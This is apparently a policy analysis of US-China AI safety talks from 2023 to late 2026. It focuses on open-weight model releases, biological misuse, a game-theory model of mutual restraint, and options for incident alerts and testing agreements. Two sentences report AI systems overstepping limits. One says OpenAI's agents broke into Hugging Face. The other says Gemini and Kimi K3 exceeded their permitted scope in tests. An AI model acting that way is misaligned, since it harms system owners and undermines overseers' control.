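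China might also ask for a smaller concession than chips. Xiao suggests that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. A short pause would do Washington little harm, but if meetings became frequent, repeated pauses could amount to a freeze on new controls. Goldstein and Salib instead want to threaten China with trade restrictions unless it agrees to a deal. That might produce an agreement, but it would also confirm Beijing's suspicions about American motives.

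### Cheating and leaks

Critics of AI arms control say that an agreement would restrain only the side that obeys it. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) explains that because AI is a general-purpose technology with both civilian and military uses, cheating is hard to detect and governments do not want to disclose what they have. It adds that nobody knows how much military advantage future systems will bring, which makes both countries reluctant to accept limits.

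The objection that cheating would be hard to detect is much stronger against limits on training models than against limits on publishing them. A laboratory can train a model in secret, but a company that wants users for its open-weight model has to tell people where to find it, so each country would notice if the other openly built a market for a forbidden model. Some cheating would still be possible. A developer could fake a safety test, or a government could ignore an anonymous upload.

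US promises, like China's, are uncertain. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Congress could also override US states' safety laws.

Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and exchanges of information, largely avoid the problem because they don't require countries to give up weapons or products. A country can abandon them easily, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. The other side then loses some information, but the change in behaviour can itself serve as a warning.

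Leaks could make even friendly cooperation dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests for biological and chemical dangers involve information relevant to national security. If one government shared a detailed report on how a model helped with a pathogen, the other government, or anyone who stole the report, might learn how to repeat the work. Joint work could also help a rival improve its models, or give it a chance to plant a hidden weakness in shared software.

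The Foreign Affairs essay answers that governments can discuss how to look for dangers without revealing what they find. For example, they could compare laboratory safety rules for trials with novices, or choose harmless stand-ins for dangerous agents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. They conclude that shared protocols and research on verification are among the more suitable subjects for cooperation between rivals.

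That answer works for much of the testing process, but the essay would keep secret the methods that experts use to get dangerous help out of a model. A tester without them may find nothing dangerous in a model that a determined attacker could misuse. If the two governments share only the safe parts of a test, one may miss dangers that the other would catch, even if both report results in the same format.

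### The American lead as a defence

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued on 20 November 2026 that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A country with the best models can find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do, and it does not have to rely on anyone else's promises.

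Bessent overstated the threat from Chinese models. Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* quotes him as saying that every AI-based attack seen today originates in them, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

The argument that a lead in AI helps defenders is sound for cyber attacks, because a laboratory that finds a flaw first can help to fix it. A lead helps less in biology. A better closed American model may speed up work on vaccines or outbreak detection, but it can't stop someone from using weights already on their computer, and a vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software update.

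In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for a temporary lead. This slightly overstates the case, because the leading closed models are still several months ahead of the open ones, and even a short lead is valuable if laboratories can keep renewing it. But his conclusion holds for misuse by non-state actors, because what they can do depends on the best model they can download, and that model improves whether or not American laboratories stay ahead of it.

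Bessent does not treat the lead as a reason to avoid talks. In the same interview he defended the leaders' agreement on human involvement in military decisions, and ten days earlier he had said the two governments expected to exchange practices for testing models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

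### Whether restricting open models backfires

Cooperation could make people less safe if the two governments agreed on the wrong measures. Gomes fears that restriction would drive users to unsupervised channels, but he does not object to every restriction. He thinks subsidised, monitored cloud services would keep more users under supervision, although those determined to avoid oversight would still leave. He would prefer to build safeguards into AI chips, but he concedes that existing chips would run without them for years.

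*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) says that widely available models help safety researchers with few resources and make it less likely that a few companies or governments will hold all the power, but also give more people the chance to cause harm.

Commey expresses the argument as a formula for when restriction works. Suppose people who are refused a model find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, whether by stealing one, copying one through distillation or downloading a foreign one. The chance that they still have no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the model would add *q* to their capability, publishing it raises their expected capability at that point by *q* × e^(−λt).

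Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes for a model at a rate of 0.95 and ordinary defenders at a rate of 0.70. After one year, publication would add 39% of the model's full value for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders, because more of the adversaries would already have found a substitute. Restriction would therefore hold back defenders more than skilled attackers, as supporters of openness expect.

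But if an amateur group has almost no chance of finding a substitute, λ is close to zero and publication adds nearly all of the model's value. Restriction may therefore be a poor policy against a state's hackers but a much better one against a small group that wants a pathogen. Developers can also give vaccine researchers access to a restricted model through a monitored service, so the researchers need not lose as much as the formula suggests.

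Gomes and Commey give good reasons to reject a general ban on open weights, but those reasons are much weaker against a narrow rule for the few models that fail a biological test.

### A game between two countries

Some of these arguments are about whether restraint is worthwhile, and others are about whether each country would keep its promise. A simple game with invented numbers separates the two questions. In the game, the United States and China each decide whether to let a developer publish a dangerous model.

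- If either country publishes, both suffer an expected harm of 10. It is still 10 if both publish, because an attacker needs only one model.
- A country that restrains its developer pays 3 in lost sales, research and influence.
- A country that publishes while the other abstains gains an extra amount, *g*, because its developer wins users the other might have had.

| | The other country restrains | The other country publishes |
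|---|---|---|
| **A country that restrains gets** | −3 | −13 |
| **A country that publishes gets** | −10 + *g* | −10 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint, at −3 each, to mutual release, at −10. Whether they can get there depends on *g*.

Suppose *g* is 4. A country that expects the other to hold back gets −3 by holding back too and −6 by publishing, so it holds back. If it expects the other to publish, it gets −13 by holding back and −10 by publishing, so it publishes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who must work together to catch a stag but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. Neither country gains by cheating, but holding back is the better choice here only if a country thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will do the same.

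Now suppose *g* is 9. If its rival holds back, a country gets −1 by publishing and −3 by holding back too. Publishing is also better if the rival publishes. Each country therefore publishes whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with −10 instead of −3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

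The game changes at *g* = 7, the harm of 10 minus the cost of 3. Below 7, an agreement mainly has to provide reassurance, but above 7 it also needs a penalty for cheating or a reward for compliance. When *g* is 9, a penalty worth a little more than 2 is enough. A threat to restrict trade, like the one Goldstein and Salib propose for a broader deal, could serve as the penalty.

Repetition also makes cooperation easier to sustain, because developers release new models every few months and the two countries face the same choice each time. With *g* at 9, a country that cheats gains 2 immediately, by getting −1 instead of −3. If the other country then stops cooperating for good, the cheater loses 7 in every later round. Keeping the promise is therefore the better choice for a government that gives each round at least 22% as much weight as the one before. Most governments are probably that patient,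 but a trade penalty would be easier to believe than a threat to let dangerous models out, which would also harm the country that carried it out.

The losses from restraint may differ between the two countries. If China loses 6 because its companies rely more on open weights, mutual restraint gives it −6. With *g* at 4, cheating also gives China −6, so it has no reason to prefer keeping its promise. The United States still has a reason, because mutual restraint gives it −3. A deal with identical duties can therefore fail because one side loses more by carrying them out.

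### If a third country publishes anyway

Gomes doubts that any one country's restrictions can contain open models. Joint restrictions by the United States and China would face a similar problem, because an attacker could use a model from France, the United Arab Emirates or another country.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a third country publishes an equally dangerous model even if the United States and China both hold back. Each then loses 3 from restraint and another 8 in expected harm, for a total payoff of −11. If both release their models, each gets −10, so mutual restraint leaves them worse off even if both keep their promises.

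The break-even point is a 70% chance of third-country publication. But assuming *g* is 4 and the third country does not reduce that gain, each country does better by cheating once the chance exceeds 30%, if the other holds back. Between 30% and 70%, both countries would benefit from an agreement that each would be tempted to break.

This is the most serious objection to a burdensome two-country deal, because it holds even if Washington and Beijing both act in good faith. But the 80% figure is invented, and for large language models the true chance over the next year or so is probably lower. Gomes cites 2025 figures from Epoch AI showing that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. All other countries shared the remaining tenth. Some of them could still train a strong model, and an American or Chinese team could move abroad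 to publish one, but few could match the leaders quickly.

Delay also has value. Suppose the harm of 10 would build up evenly over two years, and the third country needs one year to catch up. If there is an 80% chance that it then publishes, the expected added harm is 4 instead of 8. Each country would get −7 from mutual restraint, which is better than −10, and governments would have a year to improve their defences. The agreement would still be fragile, because a country that published alone would get −6 when *g* is 4.

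The objection is much stronger for biological design tools, because developers in dozens of countries already make them. If only the United States and China promised to withhold such tools, the two countries could easily lose more than the promise achieved.

### The facts behind the numbers

| Number in the game | Factual dispute |
|---|---|
| Harm if anyone publishes: 10 | How much a new open model adds to the chance of an attack, given the models and information already available |
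| Cost of restraint: 3 | How much developers, researchers, defenders and poorer countries lose if a model stays closed or comes out late |
| Gain from publishing alone: 4 or 9 | Whether a brief advantage in open models brings lasting users and influence |
| Confidence needed in the other side: 50% when *g* is 4 | Whether each country could detect a forbidden release or a false test result |
| Chance of third-country publication: 80% | Who else could train an equally dangerous model, and how soon |

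The case for restraint depends most on how much harm publication is expected to add. If publication added an expected harm of only 2, and restraint meant losing benefits worth 3, restraint would not be worthwhile even if every country complied. People who think models barely help attackers and people who think dangerous knowledge is already widely available both believe the added harm is small. The biological evidence does not settle whether they are right.

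Losing the whole AI race would be far worse than delaying one open model, but American officials often talk as if *g* were enormous. In September 2026 Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026, a trade news report). The next week he told Congress that developing more open-source AI in America was key to countering China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). Yet even if a biological test held back an American open model for a month, the leading American closed models would stay on sale.

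Abiri's view that technological leads disappear quickly suggests that the gain from cheating, *g*, is small. The huge number of models built on Alibaba's Qwen suggests that it is larger, because developers who have built on one family have a reason to stay with it. For a short delay that applies to both countries, *g* is probably closer to 4 than to 9. For a permanent ban on the strongest open models, it could well be more than 7, since the only country still publishing them would have that market almost to itself.

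A less burdensome form of restraint also changes the answer. With the 80% chance of third-country publication, mutual restraint is worthwhile if its burden is less than 2, assuming it prevents the same amount of harm. Testing a model before release might stay below that limit if the model passes, but if it fails, the developer has to change it or keep it closed, which adds to the burden.

### Which objections are decisive

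None of the objections defeats cooperation as such. Each defeats some ambitious form of it.

| Objection | What it defeats | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing suspects a trap | Limits that would keep China in second place | Duties that apply to open and closed developers in both countries |
| Beijing wants relief from export controls | A package deal that trades chips for safety promises | Talks kept apart from chip policy |
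| Only one side may obey | Limits on release without a way to check tests or punish cheating | Warnings, exchanges of information and rules about visible acts |
| Test results may leak | Sharing detailed findings about pathogens | Comparing how to run tests safely |
| An American lead is the best defence | Limits that slow the leading American laboratories | Biological tests before weights are published |
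| Restriction may reduce safety | A broad ban on open weights | Narrow rules, with monitored access for legitimate users |
| Third countries may publish anyway | Costly restraint by two countries when others can soon match them | Cheap measures, useful delays and agreements that others can join |

The arguments against cooperation would rule out all of it only if even talking did more harm than good. That might be the case if Washington had to trade advanced chips for each meeting, or if officials could not discuss testing without revealing how to make a weapon. Neither is true at present. Lee and Hedlin's point about how little the governments know comes closest to ruling out all cooperation, but this lack of knowledge only makes early talks less useful.

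The case for binding limits on publication is much weaker. It requires a danger large enough to justify the limits, a way to check what each side does, and reason to think that other countries will not soon publish similar models. Chan considers a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and he is probably right. An adviser who needs a result within a year should start with testing methods and warnings about incidents, which would be useful even if the other side proved unreliable.

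## What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2023

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for warnings about AI incidents, but two months later it was not yet working. Their other AI agreements since 2023 are also political statements, usually published separately by each side. None of them is legally binding, and none requires a developer to do anything before publishing a model's weights.

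### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The official record begins in November 2023, when President Biden met Xi in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, but in public the two governments promised only to hold official talks. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang announced the first round when they met in April 2024, according to VOV World, a Vietnamese state broadcaster.

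Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, a technology director from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Afterwards the White House said American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. The two governments issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

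Americans who worked on the talks disagree about why the talks stalled. Jake Sullivan thinks Chinese officials sincerely regarded loss of control as abstract, because Chinese companies cared more about putting AI to use than about building a system that could match humans at everything. If so, the two sides might have got further by discussing a danger that Chinese officials found more concrete, such as terrorist misuse. Daniel Remler doubts that the officials were so uninterested, since Chinese technologists follow American laboratories closely. If he is right, the Chinese delegation would probably have turned to export controls whatever the subject.

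The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Beijing as treating the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Chinese officials could therefore consider the meeting useful simply because it happened, while the Americans needed substantive progress.

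In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) notes that this followed months of reported resistance. The commitment would let either military use AI to detect incoming missiles or suggest options to a commander, as long as a person decides whether to fire, so accounts that say the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control overstate it. It also has no means of verification.

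Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they showed little interest. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it continued under the new administration.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's officials changed their minds after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, but they too became alarmed, fearing that American companies would build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

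Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up an AI "protocol", in particular to keep the models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report. This is the clearest public statement by a senior official in either government that the talks should address misuse by non-state actors.

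The written record of the summit contains much less. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers Iran, North Korea, Boeing aircraft and beef, but does not mention AI. Two days after the fact sheet appeared, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had discussed AI and agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. Some news aggregators described a signed AI pact, but neither government announced one.

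Bessent's aim is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because the only way to keep one from non-state actors is not to publish it. Neither government has said it wants to stop publication, and Bessent spoke when officials were worried mainly about Mythos.

The dialogue took four months to start. After the summit, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that the two sides had not settled who would run it, although Reuters reported that their trade negotiators were coordinating AI issues. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), also citing Reuters, reported that officials still had no firm dates. The presidents had created a Board of Trade in Beijing, but it deals with "non-sensitive goods", which the Council on Foreign Relations interpreted as excluding AI.

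### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, met in New York on 20 September. They discussed how their governments could notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that officials talked about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

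China's Commerce Ministry later said that the two men had set up an AI dialogue within the trade consultations and had already held its first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). This was the first official AI dialogue of Trump's second term.

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, Xi proposed that the two countries continue the dialogue and "jointly prevent" the misuse and malicious use of AI, and Trump replied with a general call for dialogue and cooperation. Over the next two days, each government published a list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the AI passages from both lists, which are nearly identical and were probably negotiated word by word.

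| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency contact | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

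Neither text defines what counts as an incident. The Axios report *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* adds that neither government had said which agency would use the channel.

The definition of "incident" matters a great deal for open-weight models. Suppose American testers find that a newly published Chinese model gives unusually good help with dangerous pathogens. Nobody has been hurt, and the developer has broken no law. If "incident" means an attack or a system failure, the testers' government would have no reason to use the channel until someone had misused the model, and by then people could have copied it worldwide. A warning would be more useful as soon as testers found the danger, and more useful still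 if they found it before release.

The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists this separately from the AI channel, and nothing published connects the two. A military hotline would do little to help report a dangerous model release, because armed forces do not usually supervise the companies that publish models.

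Both governments quickly described the limits of their agreement. On 26 September Trump said he did not want to integrate the two countries' AI work, because the United States was far ahead and a leader does not want to share. He also said, according to VietNamNet, that he and Xi had spent little time on AI and had mostly discussed its name. Two days later a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether the new channel followed American thinking more than Chinese. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the United Nations should be the main forum but said that China was also willing to talk to Washington directly.

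### "Super intelligence" and AI

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry has kept using "AI" in its own statements. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)).

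The American government uses "superintelligence" (SI) to mean AI, including today's chatbots. Researchers have long used the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so a lawyer or a later administration could read an agreement on "SI incidents" as covering only extremely advanced systems. That reading might exclude an open-weight model that helps a novice grow a virus, even though the Chinese text plainly covers such a model.

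In Xinhua's Korean-language readout of the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence. A summary of a conversation can use both terms, but a text that sets duties would need one definition. The simplest would be a list of the kinds of model it covers, whatever the two sides call the technology.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. According to VOA, three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that officials also planned to discuss how to manage misuse.

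The Chinese account of the meeting mentions neither subject. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The plan could include AI, but Xinhua does not say that it will.

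Trump gave more detail than the Chinese did. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have some limits, at a minimum. When the interviewer asked what "minimum" meant, he said they had not discussed the definition (張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported this as an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", which sounds like the name of a document.

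Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement still marks a change for Trump, who had been reluctant to add guardrails in September. His officials can now develop the idea he has committed to, but the announcement commits Xi to very little because the Chinese readout does not use the word "guardrails".

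Bessent gave the only detailed account of a military understanding, in a CNBC interview carried by The Straits Times, but he described it in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. If a commander launched an operation and a drone then chose its own targets, that would break the first rule but not the second. The second is closer to the Lima agreement, since it requires human involvement only in the most consequential decision.

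The Chinese readout does not mention military decisions, although its line about human control is compatible with either version. The United States had not published its own account by the following day, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Until both governments put the same wording in writing, an adviser should describe the military understanding as Bessent's account, not as an agreed text.

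### Whether the dialogue and the channel are working

Both governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue in November. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue. Bessent and He Lifeng both attended the leaders' meeting, but the published accounts do not mention a separate session. The officials may have counted the summit itself, met without announcing it or missed the deadline. If the dialogue meets only when the presidents do, it will not get much technical work done.

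The delegations were not well suited to such work either. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, named seven Americans and eight Chinese officials at the table, including the foreign, finance and trade chiefs but no science or health minister from either country. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had the most relevant job among the Americans because his department houses CAISI.

The incident channel was not operational in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that communication about AI had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. None of the accounts of Shenzhen included an announcement that the channel had opened. Direct contact can work in a crisis, but only if the right officials are still in their jobs, can be reached, and understand a technical warning well enough to act on it.

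The two-month delay alone does not show bad faith, since a secure line between rivals takes time to set up. But Xi and Wang reportedly wanted an emergency line in 2023, and three years later the two governments had still not said who would answer it. An outsider could judge progress by whether each government has named a responsible office and whether the two offices have tried a practice call.

### Misuse and biology in the official texts

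Press reports about these meetings often mention bioweapons and open-source models. The governments' joint or matching statements do not.

| Subject | What officials have said | What appears only in press or expert accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in general | The White House raised it after Geneva in 2024; Xi proposed preventing it together in September 2026 | Plans for misuse talks around the Shenzhen summit |
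| Non-state actors | Bessent named them on television in May 2026 | The reported agenda for the Beijing summit |
| Biological misuse | Not in any statement the two sides agreed or published in parallel | Background to the New York talks; analysts' comments before the Beijing summit; Chinese experts' proposals |
| Open-weight models | Not in any statement the two sides agreed or published in parallel | The reported agenda for the Beijing summit |

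The reports on biology are weak evidence of what officials discussed. VietNamNet, drawing on the Russian state broadcaster RT, says that Bessent proposed the notification system amid worries about cyber attacks, biological misuse, malfunctioning autonomous systems and threats to infrastructure. This is background to the meeting and does not show that he raised biology with He Lifeng. AFP's analysts said that AI-designed bioweapons worried both leaders, but they were giving their own judgement rather than reporting what the leaders said to each other.

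Chinese experts have been more direct. An expert at Tsinghua University, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, warned that AI could give non-state actors the ability to attack in areas including biosecurity. She called a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow work such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and shared terminology. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society likewise told DigiChina that Mythos had increased concern in both capitals about biosecurity as well as cyber attacks. These experts do not speak for their governments, but they make it easier for officials to raise the subject.

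The bilateral texts do not mention the biological danger, although both governments have acknowledged it in domestic documents. They may consider it too sensitive to discuss together, or they may not have got to it yet. American negotiators could raise it by citing Xi's own words about misuse and malicious use, which Chinese officials cannot easily dismiss as an American idea. The negotiators would still have to establish that these words cover the publication of model weights, and Beijing has good commercial reasons to say that they do not.

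### What both sides have accepted and refused

The two governments have agreed most easily on the principle that humans should stay in control. They said so about nuclear weapons in Lima, after Shenzhen Bessent said so about major military operations, and Xi says so about AI in general. The principle helps guard against accidents and wars started by machines, but it does not address terrorists who use a model to plan an attack, since they are humans in full control of an AI system.

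Washington and Beijing have also agreed to exchange views on risks and, in principle, to warn each other. Neither promise requires them to restrain a company, reveal a secret or give up a capability, and each country can decide case by case how much to say.

The two governments have been equally consistent in what they refuse. Trump will not share American advances in AI, and he has kept tightening controls on the most advanced chips while talking about guardrails. Beijing will not, in principle, let a bilateral channel replace the United Nations, and it objects to the chip controls at nearly every opportunity. Neither government has publicly refused to discuss biological tests for open-weight models, but there is no sign that either has formally proposed them, so their willingness to discuss them appears untested.

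The talks have also moved from diplomats and security officials to trade negotiators. The Fudan scholars see this as practical, because the trade teams meet often and have a stable relationship, but they also expect the dialogue to lean towards export controls. That would be a serious drawback for anyone who wants to discuss pathogens, since the same two negotiators would handle both chips and safety. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told AFP before the first session that keeping chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, but the governments have put both subjects in the same talks.

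The arrangement also ties AI safety to the trade truce, which the two countries have extended only to 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, Bessent and He may stop meeting, and the AI dialogue could lapse as the Geneva channel did. An incident channel run by permanent staff in both countries would be more likely to survive a trade dispute or a change of president.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit, which the United States is hosting at Trump's Doral golf resort in Miami. Xi has said he intends to attend. Neither government has published an AI agenda for the meeting, and the approaching end of the truce gives them plenty else to discuss. The incident channel still has no announced start date, the guardrails have no content, and no public record shows that the exchange on pre-release testing that Bessent expected has taken place. Officials could make progress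 on the channel in a few weeks because the leaders have already approved it in writing. Joint guardrails would take longer because the two governments would first have to decide which models and dangers they cover.

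## Choosing the terms of an agreement on open-weight releases

Trump and Xi have approved a channel for AI incidents and, according to Trump, some joint guardrails, but neither government has published terms for either. Officials writing those terms can choose from at least seven kinds of commitment. The mildest would only require the governments to talk to each other, and the strictest would stop companies from publishing certain models.

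The last two columns of the table are judgements about the next two years, based on what each government has said and done.

| Option | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Some secrecy about its companies' failures | The same | Agreed in principle | Agreed in principle |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some of its lead in testing | Some privacy about gaps in its testing | Likely | Likely |
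| Shared definition of dangerous capability | Freedom to judge American models by its own standard | The same for Chinese models | Possible | Possible |
| Parallel duties to test before publishing | Its voluntary approach | Speed, and some control over what outsiders learn | Unlikely soon | Possible |
| Delayed or staged release | Some momentum for American open models | More, because its companies rely on open weights | Unlikely without a scare | Unlikely without a scare |
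| Checks by hosting sites | Cheap models for its companies, if developers refuse testing | Easy access to American users | Possible, perhaps for Chinese models only | Possible at home; hostile to American tests |
| Joint ban on certain models | Part of its open-model policy | Part of its industrial strategy | Very unlikely | Very unlikely, except for narrow biological tools |

### Whether to discuss open models at all

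Experts disagree about whether open-weight models belong in the talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, an article for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose limiting the talks to an exchange of best practices between technical experts, who could discuss how to make open models more secure but not open-source policy. They argue that Beijing would see any pressure to restrict open models as a covert attempt to hold back Chinese AI, and that Washington would be asking China to give up something that American policy encourages at home. They also reject any deal in which China would restrict its open models in return for better chips.

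MacCarthy and Schonander compare their proposal with two more ambitious ones. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines for biosecurity, cyber operations and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until the two sides trust each other more.

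Loke and Casper, in The Wire China, call open-weight models an "unusually promising" subject for cooperation. Researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model and test whether it meets a standard, but outsiders can examine a closed model only if its developer gives them access. Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group, which could lead to shared standards for high-risk open models and eventually to red lines for both open and closed ones.

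Outsiders can inspect a model's weights only after publication, when the release can't be reversed and it is too late to prevent misuse. Inspection can still deter a company that plans further releases, because its government and customers would learn that it had broken the rules. This makes a testing standard easier to enforce.

MacCarthy and Schonander's objection is weaker against a biological test that applies to open and closed models alike. Both pairs of writers also propose nearly the same first step, in which experts compare how they assess risk. An adviser can support that step without deciding whether it should lead to limits on publication.

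### Incident alerts

An alert system needs an office in each country, a rule about what to report and some idea of how the recipient should respond. The governments have announced none of these. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

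Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving "its" models. Read literally, that wording would exclude the warnings that matter most for open weights, which are about dangers that American testers find in a Chinese model or Chinese testers find in an American one. A usable rule would cover any model, regardless of who made it.

Kyle Chan suggests that the US and Chinese governments share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including their methods, prompts and likely aims, as well as information about emergencies. His proposal appears in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts). He points out that the two countries have cooperated to a limited degree against terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. Information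 about misuse would come mostly from the developers of closed models, whereas evidence involving open-weight models would usually come from a police investigation or a seized computer.

Sending an alert is somewhat embarrassing for a government and may reveal how it found the problem. The most likely failure is that officials send no alerts, because they may fear that the other side will use an admission to justify sanctions. Too many trivial warnings would also make people stop reading them. But the two governments have already accepted the idea of alerts in writing, and both have something to report. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among models that exceeded their permitted scope during tests. These were accidents, not misuse, but an office that can handle warnings about accidents could also handle warnings about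 misuse.

### Exchanging methods and defining danger

To exchange testing methods, experts from both countries could compare how they recruit novices for a trial, which harmless organisms they use as stand-ins, or how they "red-team" a model (try to make it give dangerous help). In an earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) compare this to American and Soviet work on ways to monitor arms agreements, including satellite methods and on-site inspection. The comparison is useful, but the Americans and Soviets were developing methods for agreements that limited weapons, and the United States and China have no such agreement on AI.

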